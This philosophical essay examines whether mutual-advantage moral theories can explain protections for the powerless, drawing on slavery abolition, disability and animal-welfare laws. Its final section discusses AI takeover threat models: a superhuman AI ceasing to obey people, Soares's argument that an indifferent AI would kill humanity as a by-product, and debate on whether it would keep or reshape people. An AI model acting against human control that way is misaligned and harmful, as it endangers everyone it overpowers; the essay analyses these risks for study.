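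The threat of exclusion could also enforce far more demanding rules. If helping takes *c* units from each provider instead of 1, providers will comply as long as *c* is no more than 4*d*. With *d* at 0.9, the others could make each provider give up as much as 3.6 of his 4 units. The calculation would be the same if those units were spent on polishing a statue. The general result, which game theorists call the folk theorem, is that when people are likely enough to go on dealing with one another, the threat of future punishment can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour that leaves each of them better off than the punishment would. The threat explains why people obey the rule once it exists, but not why self-interested people would have chosen to enforce this rule rather than another.

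The threat also deters only providers who stop helping one at a time. If they all agree to stop, nobody punishes anybody and each gains 1 a round. The American aid cuts of 2025 were somewhat like this, because the government reduced every taxpayer's contribution at once and none faced a penalty.

### What the model establishes

Some critics claim that a mutual-advantage society could never protect the vulnerable. As Van Schoelandt points out, a single possible example answers them, and Vanderschraaf has supplied one. Other critics object that nothing guarantees this protection. Van Schoelandt concedes this but argues that a guarantee is too much to ask of a theory of justice. He leaves the question of when protection is likely to future research.

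The missing guarantee seems more serious than he allows. No theory can guarantee that people will behave well, but most theories imply that people act wrongly if they let Sesha starve. Vanderschraaf's theory implies this only in a society that already has the right convention. Van Schoelandt also notes that the vulnerable might receive the benefits of justice without having a claim to them, because the providers might owe it to one another to share. In the illustration, a provider who stops helping breaks a rule among providers, and only providers can hold him to it.

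Vanderschraaf thinks the real danger is that his theory protects too many beings. Without a contribution requirement, he argues, a society might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some nonhuman creatures. His worry and the critics' complaint both arise because, if a convention can protect any being at all, a being's nature has no bearing on whether it gets protection. In his later book he expects most communities to extend these benefits only to human beings, but his reason is that the boundary is easy to recognise.

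Eriksson's main criticism is that Vanderschraaf assumes a moral premise. His rule asks people to contribute if they can, and she sees no selfish reason for those who can contribute to accept the exception for those who cannot. Vanderschraaf has made the same complaint about Gauthier, whose Lockean proviso he regards as a natural right that Gauthier should have derived from the agreement. By that standard, Eriksson argues, Vanderschraaf's own theory is not purely one of mutual advantage either.

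Vanderschraaf could answer that he never assumed people were entirely selfish. Eriksson describes Vanderschraaf's agents as purely self-interested, but Van Schoelandt quotes Vanderschraaf as saying that his account does "not presuppose that the members of society have only egoistic preferences". If some of them are altruists, that would explain why they choose the more generous convention. But then they choose it out of altruism, and mutual advantage explains only why people keep to it.

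### Humanity alongside justice

Hume thought people had duties of humanity as well as duties of justice, so he did not need to fit the vulnerable into justice. Sugden defends this position using Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). The rules of property and promising puzzled Hume because people have no natural inclination to follow them, and he used mutual advantage to explain how those rules began. He thought parental care and relief of the poor needed no such explanation, because sympathy already inclines people to both and people blame anyone who lacks that sympathy.

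Sugden argues that Hume saw duties of humanity as binding rather than as optional charity. On this reading, Hume thought a father's duty to look after his children was as strict as a duty to repay a debt, and humanity differed from justice in what causes the feeling of obligation. The law also made some help for the weak compulsory. Every parish in eighteenth-century Britain had to support its destitute inhabitants, and paid for this through a tax on property.

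This reply accepts the critics' conclusion, so it doesn't help a theorist who wants to derive all of morality from self-interest. Humane concern can also leave people out. For example, British parishes supported their own poor while British ships carried captives across the Atlantic.

Sugden also uses Hume's ideas to explain how self-interest and humanity might work together. In his model of workers' mutual aid, one randomly chosen worker falls ill in each period, and the others decide whether to contribute. A worker who fails to help someone in good standing loses his own good standing, and with it his right to be helped, until he contributes again. Sugden then adds a few people who can fall ill but can never contribute, and treats them as always in good standing. If there are not too many of them, nobody gains by breaking the rule.

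This is essentially Vanderschraaf's result, but Sugden denies that the arrangement is mutually advantageous. He imagines such schemes growing out of understandings between pairs of people, such as two farmers who agree to help with each other's harvests. A farmer who can help would have no reason to reach such an understanding with one who never could.

Sugden thinks ordinary psychology could lead the members of an existing scheme to include the vulnerable. They could easily move from "everyone who isn't sick should contribute" to "everyone who isn't sick should contribute if they can". They might also think it inhumane to exclude a neighbour who, through no fault of her own, cannot meet the entry requirements. Once the new rule is established, everyone has a selfish reason to follow it, and people resent those who break it.

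This is probably the most convincing explanation of how some protections arise and last. It fits the American schooling law well, because taxpayers were already paying to educate other children and the courts would not let schools exclude those who had least to offer. It fits British policy on the slave trade less well, since captives in West Africa were not close to being members of any British scheme of cooperation. It does not fit the inclusion of octopuses in the Sentience Act at all. Even where the explanation works, people first include the vulnerable out of humanity or a habit of generalising, and only later keep protecting them out of self-interest.

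### Accepting the exclusion

Gauthier did not try to include the vulnerable. He advised "trusting theory rather than intuition" and asked readers offended by his conclusions how much an intuition could count if morality is to be part of rational choice. Van Schoelandt quotes Vallentyne's observation that this position also leaves out children and future generations.

This has some merit. Moral intuitions have often been wrong, and many people once found slavery natural. A theorist who adjusts his theory to fit every strong feeling cannot use it to correct any of them. The amoral people Gauthier hoped to persuade will also not be swayed by learning that others feel strongly about Sesha. And the theory does not forbid anyone to be kind to her.

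But if Vanderschraaf is right about the proviso, Gauthier relied on a moral conviction to stop the strong from profiting by past coercion, and then dismissed a similar conviction about disabled people. His point that people break extorted agreements would support the proviso without that conviction, but then it would protect only people whose compliance the strong need.

Eriksson points out another problem with accepting whatever self-interested people would agree to. Their agreement may leave some people without enough to survive, and a theorist who makes agreement the only standard of justice has to call that result just.

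On Gauthier's theory, a patient who could offer nothing had no claim of her own against the doctors who killed her in Aktion T4. Gauthier did not advocate such killings, and he could have objected that they endanger everyone else, as Galen warned in his sermon. But most people are more certain that the doctors wronged their patients than that moral rules must benefit everyone who keeps them, which is a reason to give up the theory instead of the intuition. A contractarian can still consistently prefer the theory.

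## What the history of moral change can show about which moral theory is correct

The table sets the main cases against the three tests.

| Case | Lacked power? | Net cost to protectors? | For the sake of the protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression of the slave trade, 1807–67 | Yes | Yes, of disputed size | Largely, with religion and national pride |
| Robert Carter's deed, 1791 | Mostly | Yes, large | Yes |
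| French abolition in Saint-Domingue, 1793–94 | No | No, France needed soldiers | Partly |
| British emancipation, 1833 | Partly, since slaves could revolt | Yes, for taxpayers | Largely |
| Thirteenth Amendment, 1865 | Partly | Little for the North | Partly |
| British Reform Act, 1832 | No | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Schooling for profoundly disabled children, 1975 | Yes, apart from their parents | Yes, small for each taxpayer | Probably |
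| Americans with Disabilities Act, 1990 | No | Supporters expected savings | Partly |
| Laws against cages for hens | Yes | Yes, small for each shopper | Probably |
| Britain's Sentience Act, 2022 | Yes | Almost none | Yes |

Four cases come close to passing all three tests: the abolition of the slave trade, Carter's deed, the schooling law and the cage laws. Only Carter clearly gave up a large share of his own wealth. These cases are evidence against the claim that people are moral only for advantage. But they were chosen because they are successes, so they can't show how often the powerful behave this way.

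### The inclusivist anomaly

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), make the fullest case against explanations of this kind. They start from a common evolutionary account, in which morality evolved because it helped members of a group to cooperate and so to compete with other groups. If that were the whole story, moral concern should extend only to beings who can help or harm the group. They call the gap between this expectation and modern morality the "inclusivist anomaly", and they point to four features of modern morality:

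- Many people think they owe animals decent treatment for the animals' own sake.
- People expect moral rules to apply to everyone alike, so that race or sex alone cannot justify treating someone differently.
- Human rights law gives every person claims against his or her own government.
- People accept duties to those who can neither threaten them nor contribute, such as severely disabled people.

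Buchanan and Powell stress that governments spend money on these commitments, so they are more than talk. But the four are not equally good evidence. Women and racial minorities could work, organise and protest, so a bargain might explain much of what they won. Governments also have selfish reasons to respect human rights, since, as Buchanan and Powell mention, trade deals, alliances and loans sometimes depend on it. Someone had to want those conditions, but a government that meets them to get a loan is not showing concern for its citizens. The anomaly therefore rests mostly on animals and people with profound disabilities. Even there, one of Buchanan and Powell's examples, the American law on humane slaughter, excludes poultry.

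They then reject three evolutionary explanations. The simplest is that inclusive morality is an adaptation, a trait that spread because it helped people to survive and reproduce. Early humans depended on hunting animals and later on putting them to work, so a group that gave animals moral claims would have had less meat, skins and labour. A group that applied its rules to outsiders would have lost chances to exploit weaker neighbours, and stronger neighbours who did not do the same could have preyed on it. If inclusive morality were instead a recent adaptation to a connected world in which societies gain by treating one another well, that would not explain concern for animals, which people can still exploit at a profit.

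Another explanation is signalling. A peacock's tail makes him easier to catch, so a male who survives with a large one must be strong. Likewise, generosity to the helpless might show potential mates that a person has resources to spare. Buchanan and Powell answer that nobody has shown that such generosity wins enough mates to outweigh what the giver gives up. They consider only mates, but a good reputation among voters and customers is a likelier reward. Even that reward doesn't explain why the voters and customers care about the powerless.

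The third explanation is that inclusive morality is a by-product of another evolved trait. Female spotted hyenas, for example, have a greatly enlarged clitoris, which biologists explain as a side effect of selection for aggression. Aggressive females get more food for their young, and the testosterone that makes them aggressive also enlarges the organ. Buchanan and Powell say that nobody has shown how any evolved trait could have produced inclusive morality in a comparable way.

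An evolved response can also misfire in conditions it did not evolve for. Unrelated children who grow up together on Israeli kibbutzim rarely marry, apparently because childhood closeness triggers an aversion that evolved to prevent incest. Pictures of distant suffering might likewise trigger empathy that evolved for neighbours. Buchanan and Powell reply that closeness is not enough to produce mercy, since many of the killers in the Rwandan genocide used machetes on their neighbours. They also ask why campaigners would try to widen other people's empathy.

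Buchanan and Powell's main argument against the by-product explanation is that inclusive morality appeared too late. People have been able to follow norms, take another's point of view and notice inconsistency for at least tens of thousands of years, yet inclusive morality became common only very recently. A by-product should appear along with its cause. If hyenas had become aggressive 100,000 years before their anatomy changed, nobody would accept the testosterone explanation. Buchanan and Powell allow that a by-product might appear only after some change in the environment, but they say defenders of the by-product explanation must identify that change.

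Defenders of morality as mutual advantage could use Buchanan and Powell's theory to explain why inclusive morality took so long to spread. In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell (2016) argue that hostility to outsiders is a flexible response to signs of threat that people detect as they grow up. Their book lists conditions that favour this hostility, including physical insecurity, disease and fierce competition between groups, and describes inclusive morality as a "luxury good" that becomes widespread only where people have escaped such conditions. Widespread security is recent, so someone who thinks inclusive morality is a misfiring instinct can also expect it to have spread late.

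The delay raises a similar question about Buchanan and Powell's preferred explanation, that people can reflect on their norms and revise them even against their own interests. Ancient people could presumably reason too. Buchanan and Powell accept that this capacity may develop and operate only in favourable surroundings, but then the delay does not support reasoning over a misfiring instinct as the explanation.

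They argue mainly against conservatives who infer from evolution that concern for outsiders has reached its limit. In the book, they do not target Gauthier's theory of justification, which does not depend on how moral feelings evolved.

### Kitcher on cooperation and retaliation

Kitcher's *Précis of The Ethical Project* (2012) explains moral change by the problems people have in living together. On his account, early humans were limited altruists. They sometimes adjusted their wishes to those of others without expecting a return, which let them live in groups, but their frequent failures to do so caused constant quarrels. They began to agree on rules, probably about sharing food and avoiding violence. Kitcher therefore regards ethics as a social technology that people invented to remedy these "altruism failures". Trade between bands may later have extended some protection to outsiders.

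In Kitcher's account, early humans already care about one another a little, so he is not a mutual-advantage theorist in Gauthier's sense. But Buchanan and Powell interpret him as thinking that people extend moral concern to outsiders who are useful or dangerous. They quote his claim that great inequality cannot last now that the poor and oppressed have growing "technological possibilities for violent retaliation".

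Retaliation has had mixed results. It won freedom in Saint-Domingue, but it led to harsher laws in Virginia and fewer assembly seats for Russian peasants. Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, adds that the world's richest people have been very good at shielding themselves from the costs of inequality. Kitcher suggests that domestication created a larger cooperative society that includes animals. That might cover hens, but it does not cover octopuses, and it would not explain why hens went so long without any benefit.

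Buchanan's deeper objection is that Kitcher gives ethics two functions, preventing costly conflict and making people responsive to one another whether or not conflict threatens. In a small band that needed every adult, each could threaten to stop cooperating, so keeping the peace required taking everyone's wishes into account. Once some people became much more powerful than others, they could keep the peace by frightening the rest. Repression may therefore serve the first function. If ethics instead exists to serve the second, Kitcher has built something very like a moral commitment into his starting point.

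Kitcher (2012), in *Afterthoughts*, answers that quarrels are symptoms of people's limited responsiveness. He thinks people had to treat this cause, and in a small band they could do so only by attending to everyone. This is a reasonable account of why early rules might have been inclusive, but it does not explain why a ruling group that can suppress quarrels would address their cause. Buchanan therefore seems to have the stronger argument here.

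Kitcher concedes that his book neglected how moral reasoning contributes to progress. He also says that much of the progress so far came from fortunate shifts in power, when excluded people's voices "became too loud to ignore". This account fits the wars over Saint-Domingue well but the campaign against the slave trade poorly, because captives on the African coast could not make themselves heard in Parliament. Buchanan also gives power a larger role in *The Perpetual Struggle* than he did before, arguing that the struggle between hierarchy and resistance is a major driver of moral change and that both sides use moral argument as a weapon.

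### Whether inclusion survives hard times

The philosopher Hanno Sauer thinks Buchanan and Powell concede too much to their conservative opponents. In *Butchering Benevolence* (2019), he argues that if inclusive morality needs safety and prosperity, it will be out of reach in poor and violent places, where people need it most, and the conservatives would then be right about the cases that matter.

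Sauer suggests relying less on empathy, and he offers two alternatives. One is disgust, which is powerful, and what people find disgusting can change quickly. He thinks discrimination against gay people declined largely because others stopped finding them disgusting, which didn't require feeling more empathy for them. The other is to design institutions that make good behaviour less dependent on good motives. A market gets millions of strangers to cooperate, though few of them care about one another, and elections give ambitious politicians a reason to serve the majority.

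These institutions do little for beings who lack power. Markets benefit those with something to sell, and elections benefit those who can vote. A hen can do neither, so she depends on the motives that Sauer wants to bypass. Courts support his view better, since the judges who ruled that Timothy W. was entitled to schooling were applying a general rule and needed no special feeling for him. But legislators had to want such a rule before judges could apply it.

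Sauer's objection matters more for forecasting than for the explanatory claim. A person who shares food only when she has plenty may still share it out of concern. But if people usually stop acting on concern once protecting the powerless becomes a heavy burden, a mutual-advantage theorist can fairly say that concern explains only a small part of how people behave.

### How far animal laws should shift belief

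An example with invented numbers shows how much the evidence from animal laws might be worth. Suppose there are two explanations of moral behaviour. On the first, people support a protection only if they expect to gain from it. On the second, they will also accept a small loss for beings who can never repay them. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds between the two:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if people have such concern ÷ its probability if they act only for advantage)

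| Evidence | Probability with concern | Probability with advantage only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on bull-baiting | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| A ban on barren hen cages | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 |
| No country gives up farming animals for meat | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

The baiting ban has a likelihood ratio close to 1 because it also served public order, so people might have supported it without caring about bulls. The cage ban is harder to explain by mutual advantage, though not impossible, because the law may have brought some benefit that outsiders have missed. The survival of meat farming is slight evidence against the explanation that concern for animals drove these changes.

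Multiplying even odds by 1.25, 6 and 0.8 gives odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86 per cent, that people have some concern for animals. Nearly all of the change comes from the cage ban. A reader who thinks that fear of disease could easily have produced that law might raise the probability of the ban without concern for animals from 0.05 to 0.15, which cuts its ratio to 2 and the final probability to 67 per cent. Someone who keeps the original numbers but starts with odds of nine to one against such concern ends at 40 per cent.

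The result also depends on how much concern the second explanation attributes to people. If that explanation were that people give an animal's suffering about as much weight as their own, meat farming would be very surprising, and its probability might be 0.02 instead of 0.8. With the other numbers unchanged, someone who began with even odds would end up about 13 per cent confident in the second explanation. The same evidence can therefore support the view that people care somewhat about animals and count heavily against the view that they care a great deal.

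Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence is independent of the others, given the explanation. Cage bans in five European countries that follow the same directive are not independent, and counting them separately would turn a ratio of 6 into 7,776. California's second vote on farm animals is also weaker evidence than its first, because it came from much the same electorate.

The laws are not evidence for or against a theory of justification, such as Gauthier's account of what people owe one another. People may do more or less than they owe, so the laws are equally probable whether his account is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds that the account is correct do not change.

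### The circularity objection

A critic who wants to refute Gauthier therefore has to say something about the worth of moral change as well as its causes. The argument would go like this:

Premise 1: People came to believe that they owe protection to beings who can neither repay nor harm them.

Premise 2: In coming to believe this, they corrected a moral mistake.

Premise 3: If mutual-advantage morality were correct, the new belief would be false.

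Conclusion: Mutual-advantage morality is not correct.

The argument is valid, but history supports only the first premise, because beliefs also change for the worse. In the early twentieth century, many American legislators came to believe that states should sterilise "feeble-minded" people, and few people now take this as evidence for eugenics. So the critic needs the second premise, which a contractarian will reject because it assumes that the powerless have moral claims.

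Many writers take moral progress for granted. Gibbard, reviewing *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, writes that vast general progress in recent centuries "seems undeniable". Buchanan calls human rights law a direct repudiation of the view that moral standing depends on strategic capacities, and names Gauthier as its clearest exponent. But even if human rights treaties do repudiate this view, that shows only that their drafters disagreed with it.

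The critic can reply that the wrongness of slavery is more certain than any philosophical theory, but that argument doesn't need the history, since someone who knew nothing about abolition could make it. The history adds something only if the way people changed their minds gives some reason to think they were correcting a mistake.

### Reasoning that widens concern

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks reasoning gives people such grounds. Singer (1981) took the title of *The Expanding Circle* from the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who described concern spreading from the family to a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals. Singer argues that living in a group forces people to defend their conduct to one another. Someone who wants a larger share of meat has to offer a reason that others could accept, such as his skill as a hunter, and must then let the same reason count for them. Once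 people argue in this way, they can notice that their group is only one among many, and they find it hard to say why its members' interests should matter more. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it can take people further than they meant to go.

If people widened their concern because they noticed that they had been arbitrary, the change looks like the correction of an error. But consistency permits several conclusions. A person can consistently hold that everyone should favour his own group. Gauthier's contractors are also consistent, since each accepts that others need to consider his interests only if he has something to offer them. To condemn that rule as arbitrary, Singer needs the further premise that suffering matters equally no matter who suffers. Many people find this premise compelling, but a contractarian can reject it without contradicting himself.

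### Convergence as evidence of moral truth

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues that values in many societies have become more liberal over many centuries, meaning that people increasingly accept moral equality and object to needless violence and coercion. Slavery, judicial torture and wars of conquest all lost respectability. He thinks those who deny that people can know moral truths have no good explanation of this trend, and that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct and people are gradually discovering it.

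Agreement is good evidence of truth when people reach it independently. If ten surveyors who never met give the same height for a mountain, they are probably close, but if nine of them copied the first, there is only one measurement. The end of the slave trade was more like the copying, since Britain used treaties and warships to make other countries give it up. Trade, conquest and colonial schooling spread many other liberal ideas, whether or not they were true. Huemer might answer that the ideas also had to appeal to the people who received them, and that some, like the demand for racial equality, appealed strongly to people Europeans had conquered. But those people also had an interest in demanding equality, because they would benefit from it.

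The trend is also uneven. People kill far more farm animals than they did a century ago, even though more of them now say that cruelty to animals is wrong. Buchanan and Powell welcome the trend but describe it as not inevitable and perhaps not even probable.

Even if Huemer is right, much of the trend fits both Gauthier's view and his critics'. A contractarian also opposes needless violence among people who can cooperate, and he can support free trade and equal rights for workers. Only the part of the trend that concerns beings without power is evidence against Gauthier, and the part that concerns animals is recent and patchy.

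Kitcher doubts that reformers discover moral truths. His example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker whose employer asked him to draw up a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. Woolman did it but felt uneasy, and after years of discussion with other Quakers he became a leading opponent of slavery. Kitcher compares him with Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays because he saw them make a screen glow. Kitcher can find no similar event that revealed the wrongness of slavery to Woolman but not to the thousands of others who did the same kind of work.

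Kitcher therefore defines moral progress without mentioning truth. People make progress when their rules remedy altruism failures better, much as engineers make progress when a vehicle carries people faster. But Woolman's opponents denied that ignoring a slave's wishes was an altruism failure, so the definition does not settle who was right. Kitcher says people settled the question through conversation, and he admits that the conversation excluded slaves.

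### How abolitionists corrected biased thinking

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson takes up the circularity objection, asking how anyone can tell "without begging the question" whether a change of norms was progress. Her answer, in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), is to judge how people changed their minds. If they were removing biases or learning from experience, we have some reason to trust the result. According to the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she likens moral inquiry to scientific inquiry. A scientist can judge that one drug trial was better than another before knowing which drug works, and Anderson hopes to compare moral inquiries in the same way.

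The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes a lecture that begins with John Newton, an English slave trader. Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade while he worked in it. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. He had already seen how slavers treated their captives, so ignorance of the facts does not explain his earlier attitude. More likely, he had never had to defend a business that everyone around him accepted.

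Slaveholders had an obvious bias, since they profited from believing that slavery was right and rarely had to answer to the people they owned. Abolitionists weakened this bias by arranging for former slaves to speak and publish, which let people who had been told that Africans could not reason hear their arguments directly. Some converts also acted against their own interests. The Sheffield cutlers who petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 expected to lose sales if it ended, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain their belief that it was wrong.

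Anderson's other method is the "experiment in living", in which a society tries out a new arrangement and learns from the result. Defenders of slavery often claimed that freed people would not work. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) examines how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried to organise free labour after slavery. Many planters judged these experiments by how much sugar or cotton the estates produced. Many freed people preferred to farm for themselves, so they might consider an experiment a success even if an estate lost its workers. Anderson argues that freed people, by contesting the terms of their work, changed how others understood freedom. She thinks societies are more likely to correct their moral biases when everyone affected can help set up and interpret such experiments.

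Anderson's answer to the circularity objection is the most convincing of these, because people who have not yet agreed on a verdict can often agree that the judge should have no stake in the case. But her answer is still partly circular, because anyone who demands that the powerless be included already assumes that they matter. A contractarian can welcome the correction of factual errors, such as the belief that Africans could not reason. He has less reason to agree that everyone affected should have a say, because on his theory only those with something to offer or threaten have a claim to be heard.

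Her method is also weakest for the beings who matter most to the argument against Gauthier. Former slaves could describe slavery, but hens can't describe living in a cage, and Sesha can't tell anyone how to interpret an experiment. Studying their behaviour, as Birch and his colleagues did with octopuses and crabs, can correct mistakes about what they feel, but it can't show that their feelings create a duty.

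### Street's challenge and the contractarian's reply

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the American philosopher Sharon Street gives a reason to distrust moral convictions in general. She argues that natural selection has heavily influenced what people value, for example by making them care for their children. Moral realists, who believe in moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, must then explain how this influence relates to those truths. If the two are unrelated, evolution could have led people to the truth only by a remarkable coincidence. If realists say instead that evolution favoured people who could detect moral truths, they need evidence for that, and a simpler explanation is that people who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not they had a duty to care for them.

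Her challenge threatens Huemer's argument most directly, because he is a realist. The natural reply uses the inclusivist anomaly. Evolution easily explains why people favour their families, but it does not easily explain why they care about strangers and hens, so their beliefs about what they owe strangers and hens are less open to suspicion. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) make a similar argument for impartial benevolence in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason*. The reply helps only if people reached these impartial beliefs by reasoning well. If the beliefs come from a misfired instinct, their lack of evolutionary benefit does not make them more likely to be true.

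Street's argument doesn't help mutual-advantage theorists much either. Evolution can also explain why people feel so sure that their own interests give them reasons to act. Gauthier is less vulnerable to this point than a realist, since he does not claim that anyone's interests have value apart from what people prefer. But if an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit a conviction, this conviction about self-interest would be among the first discredited.

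For anyone who gives moral convictions some weight, the history helps to show how much each one deserves. The belief that slavery was natural flourished among people who profited from it and did not have to listen to slaves. The belief that slavery was wrong survived open argument, and some people who stood to lose by it came to accept it, which makes it more trustworthy. This comparison will not move a contractarian who gives moral intuitions no weight. He can agree that abolitionists were less biased than slaveholders and still say that both were reporting their feelings. But he should then also give no weight to the conviction, which many people do not share, that a person's reasons all come from that person's own preferences.

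## Whether a superhuman AI would care for people it does not need

British households once paid more for sugar so that traders would ship fewer Africans to Brazil and Cuba, and Californians voted for stricter farm-animal laws after earlier ones had raised the price of eggs. If people sometimes accept losses for beings who can do nothing for them, a superhuman AI might do the same for people. Nobody has built a superhuman AI, which here means a system so much more capable than people that they could neither force it to do anything nor usefully help it.

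People would be in the position of Hume's imaginary creatures relative to a superhuman AI that did not need them. Hume relied on human sympathy to protect those creatures, but an AI may have nothing like it. Even if Gauthier is wrong and the strong do owe something to the weak, that obligation protects the weak only if the strong act on it.

### Care, cooperation and deference

The AI researcher Richard Ngo divides morality into care, cooperation and deference. Caring about someone means valuing their welfare, as the carer understands it. Cooperating with them means respecting their ability to pursue their own goals, which calls for honesty and fairness. Deferring to them means obeying them out of loyalty or respect for authority.

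Ngo thinks care, cooperation and deference each suit a different balance of power. People care for infants and animals, cooperate with others about as capable as themselves, and defer to leaders and institutions they trust to know better.

Cooperation covers most of what mutual-advantage theorists mean by morality. Ngo notes that even a selfish agent can have reason to cooperate, since someone who cheats today may need a partner later. But that reason disappears once the other party has nothing to offer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects AIs to return people's favours only while people can still benefit them, and points out that people often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens.

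Many AI developers hope their systems will defer to people, and train them to do what users intend. Ngo thinks deference is unnatural for an agent much more capable than those around it. When the strong obey the weak in human societies, it is usually because other strong people back the weak. A general may obey a child king, for instance, because other generals would punish him if he didn't. Developers may still manage to make a superhuman AI obedient, but if it ever stopped obeying, people could not make it start again.

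Care would then be the only one of Ngo's attitudes that still protected people, because it doesn't depend on what they can do. But Ngo observes that unlimited care would mean gathering resources until additional resources did little good, then using them to produce happy lives, which need not be the lives of anyone who exists now. He therefore also values existing agents' ability to pursue their own goals.

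A self-interested agent might act as if it cared about the weak by following the policy it would have chosen before it knew whether it would be strong or weak, much as Rawls's parties choose behind the veil of ignorance. That policy would probably protect the weak. But an AI that already knows it is strong has no obvious selfish reason to follow a policy it never actually chose. Ngo treats the idea only as an interesting direction.

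### What an indifferent AI would do

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI indifferent to people would kill them as a by-product of other projects. It could use living things, like everything else, for energy. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. He adds that people who had built one superhuman AI could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever.

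Soares answers the objection that people haven't killed all the cows by saying that people don't yet know how to turn the same materials into something more useful than a cow. His other example is horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived and which now survive mostly because people like them. He accepts that an AI that liked people would spare them in the same way, but he thinks making it care even a little is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it good goals.

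His argument has remained conditional. In a 2025 interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that people tend to die as a side effect if AIs don't care about them at all and put the world's resources to their own uses. This seems right, but most of the disagreement is about whether an AI would be completely indifferent to people.

### Christiano's argument from human kindness

Paul Christiano, an American researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, took up that question with Soares in online discussions in 2023. He thought an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, and that letting one happen would probably be a mistake even if it killed nobody, because people could never undo it. But he objected to Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky treating death as close to certain.

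Christiano began by guessing that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100. People spend far more than that on looking after the environment and on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI would therefore need only a very weak preference for human survival to keep people alive.

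He then argued that such a preference is plausible because humans have one. People care a little about what weak creatures want, and he thought it safe to say that they would collectively give well over a millionth of their resources to protect whatever weak agents exist. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, so he argued that it would be odd to be 90 per cent confident that AIs will have less than a millionth as much of this kindness as humans do.

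The earlier cases support his figure. A millionth of the world's yearly output is about $100 million. British egg producers alone spent several times that to replace barren cages, though over several years. Britain's patrols, diplomacy and courts against the slave trade cost about 500 millionths of its national income a year.

One objection is that Christiano picked out kindness because people happen to have it. This would be a good objection if he had predicted that AIs will enjoy ice cream, which is a peculiarly human taste. But he points out that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind, whatever the species' own tastes were.

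Another objection is that human kindness is an accident. Yudkowsky lists about ten things that helped produce it, including the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to predict what others will do, and religion. He thinks an AI's history will be so different that it is very unlikely to end up kind. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the list. He thinks that if many separate things can produce kindness, other minds will probably have some of them.

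Some invented numbers show where they disagree. Suppose there are ten possible causes of kindness, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being present in the development of an AI. If any one of them is enough to produce a little kindness, the chance of getting some is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If all ten causes have to be present together, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being present, the chance is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Christiano thinks each cause on Yudkowsky's list adds a little, and nothing in the list suggests that they work only in combination. But the 20 per cent is a guess, and the causes may not be independent. If most of them depend on having evolved in small groups of rough equals, an AI might have none.

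Christiano was more persuaded by the objection that evolution shaped people's feelings before they were clever enough to notice when kindness was a disadvantage, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. He replied that continued training would remove kindness only if it made the AI do worse in training, and that spending a trillionth of its resources on kindness would make little difference either way.

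He also acknowledged that people kill cows when it helps them get something they want, which limits his argument. Participants in later discussions noted that people devote far more resources to using animals than to protecting them, so a millionth part of kindness does little for a being that is worth exploiting. A superhuman AI that didn't need people would have no reason to farm them, and it might treat them more like animals that live where someone wants to build. Some of those animals are protected and others aren't. British developers, for example, have to protect great crested newts but not ants.

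### Ways of caring that would not help

Soares's main reply was that an AI could care about people in many ways, most of which would not keep them alive and well. He doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If he could satisfy the preferences of every fish for $5, he might do it, but he would prefer to spend the $5 on helping the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship, which the fish might not want. Soares argued that even when the strong could easily give the weak what they want, they may not do so if they prefer something slightly different.

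He also thought it hard to say what satisfying someone's preferences means. If an AI granted people any wish, only the most careful would survive. The AI would have to decide whether to satisfy a baby's present preferences or those of the adult the baby could become. People might also agree to every step of a series of changes and end up as something they would have rejected at the start.

Christiano answered that ordinary people who want to help someone ask what that person wants, and try something else if the person hates the proposed help. An AI that did the same would soon learn that people don't want to die, without having to work out what they would want after ideal reflection. Another participant pointed out that someone afraid of ruining a weaker species by helping it can leave it alone.

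Soares said the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep people and warp them in a direction it preferred, rather than kill them. This would not be much better. Another participant asked why an AI with a trace of human kindness would not also have a trace of the human taste for power or for the suffering of enemies, and said he might prefer death to the result. Christiano accepted that an AI might have preferences about people that conflicted with their own. He had been arguing only against the idea that it would have no preferences about people.

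Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were writing, raised a different problem. He expects a powerful mind's kindness to change if it thinks about kindness for long enough. It may see no reason to favour existing people over better beings it could create, and so replace existing people with those beings. This resembles Ngo's unlimited care, which is concern for happy lives but not for anyone in particular.

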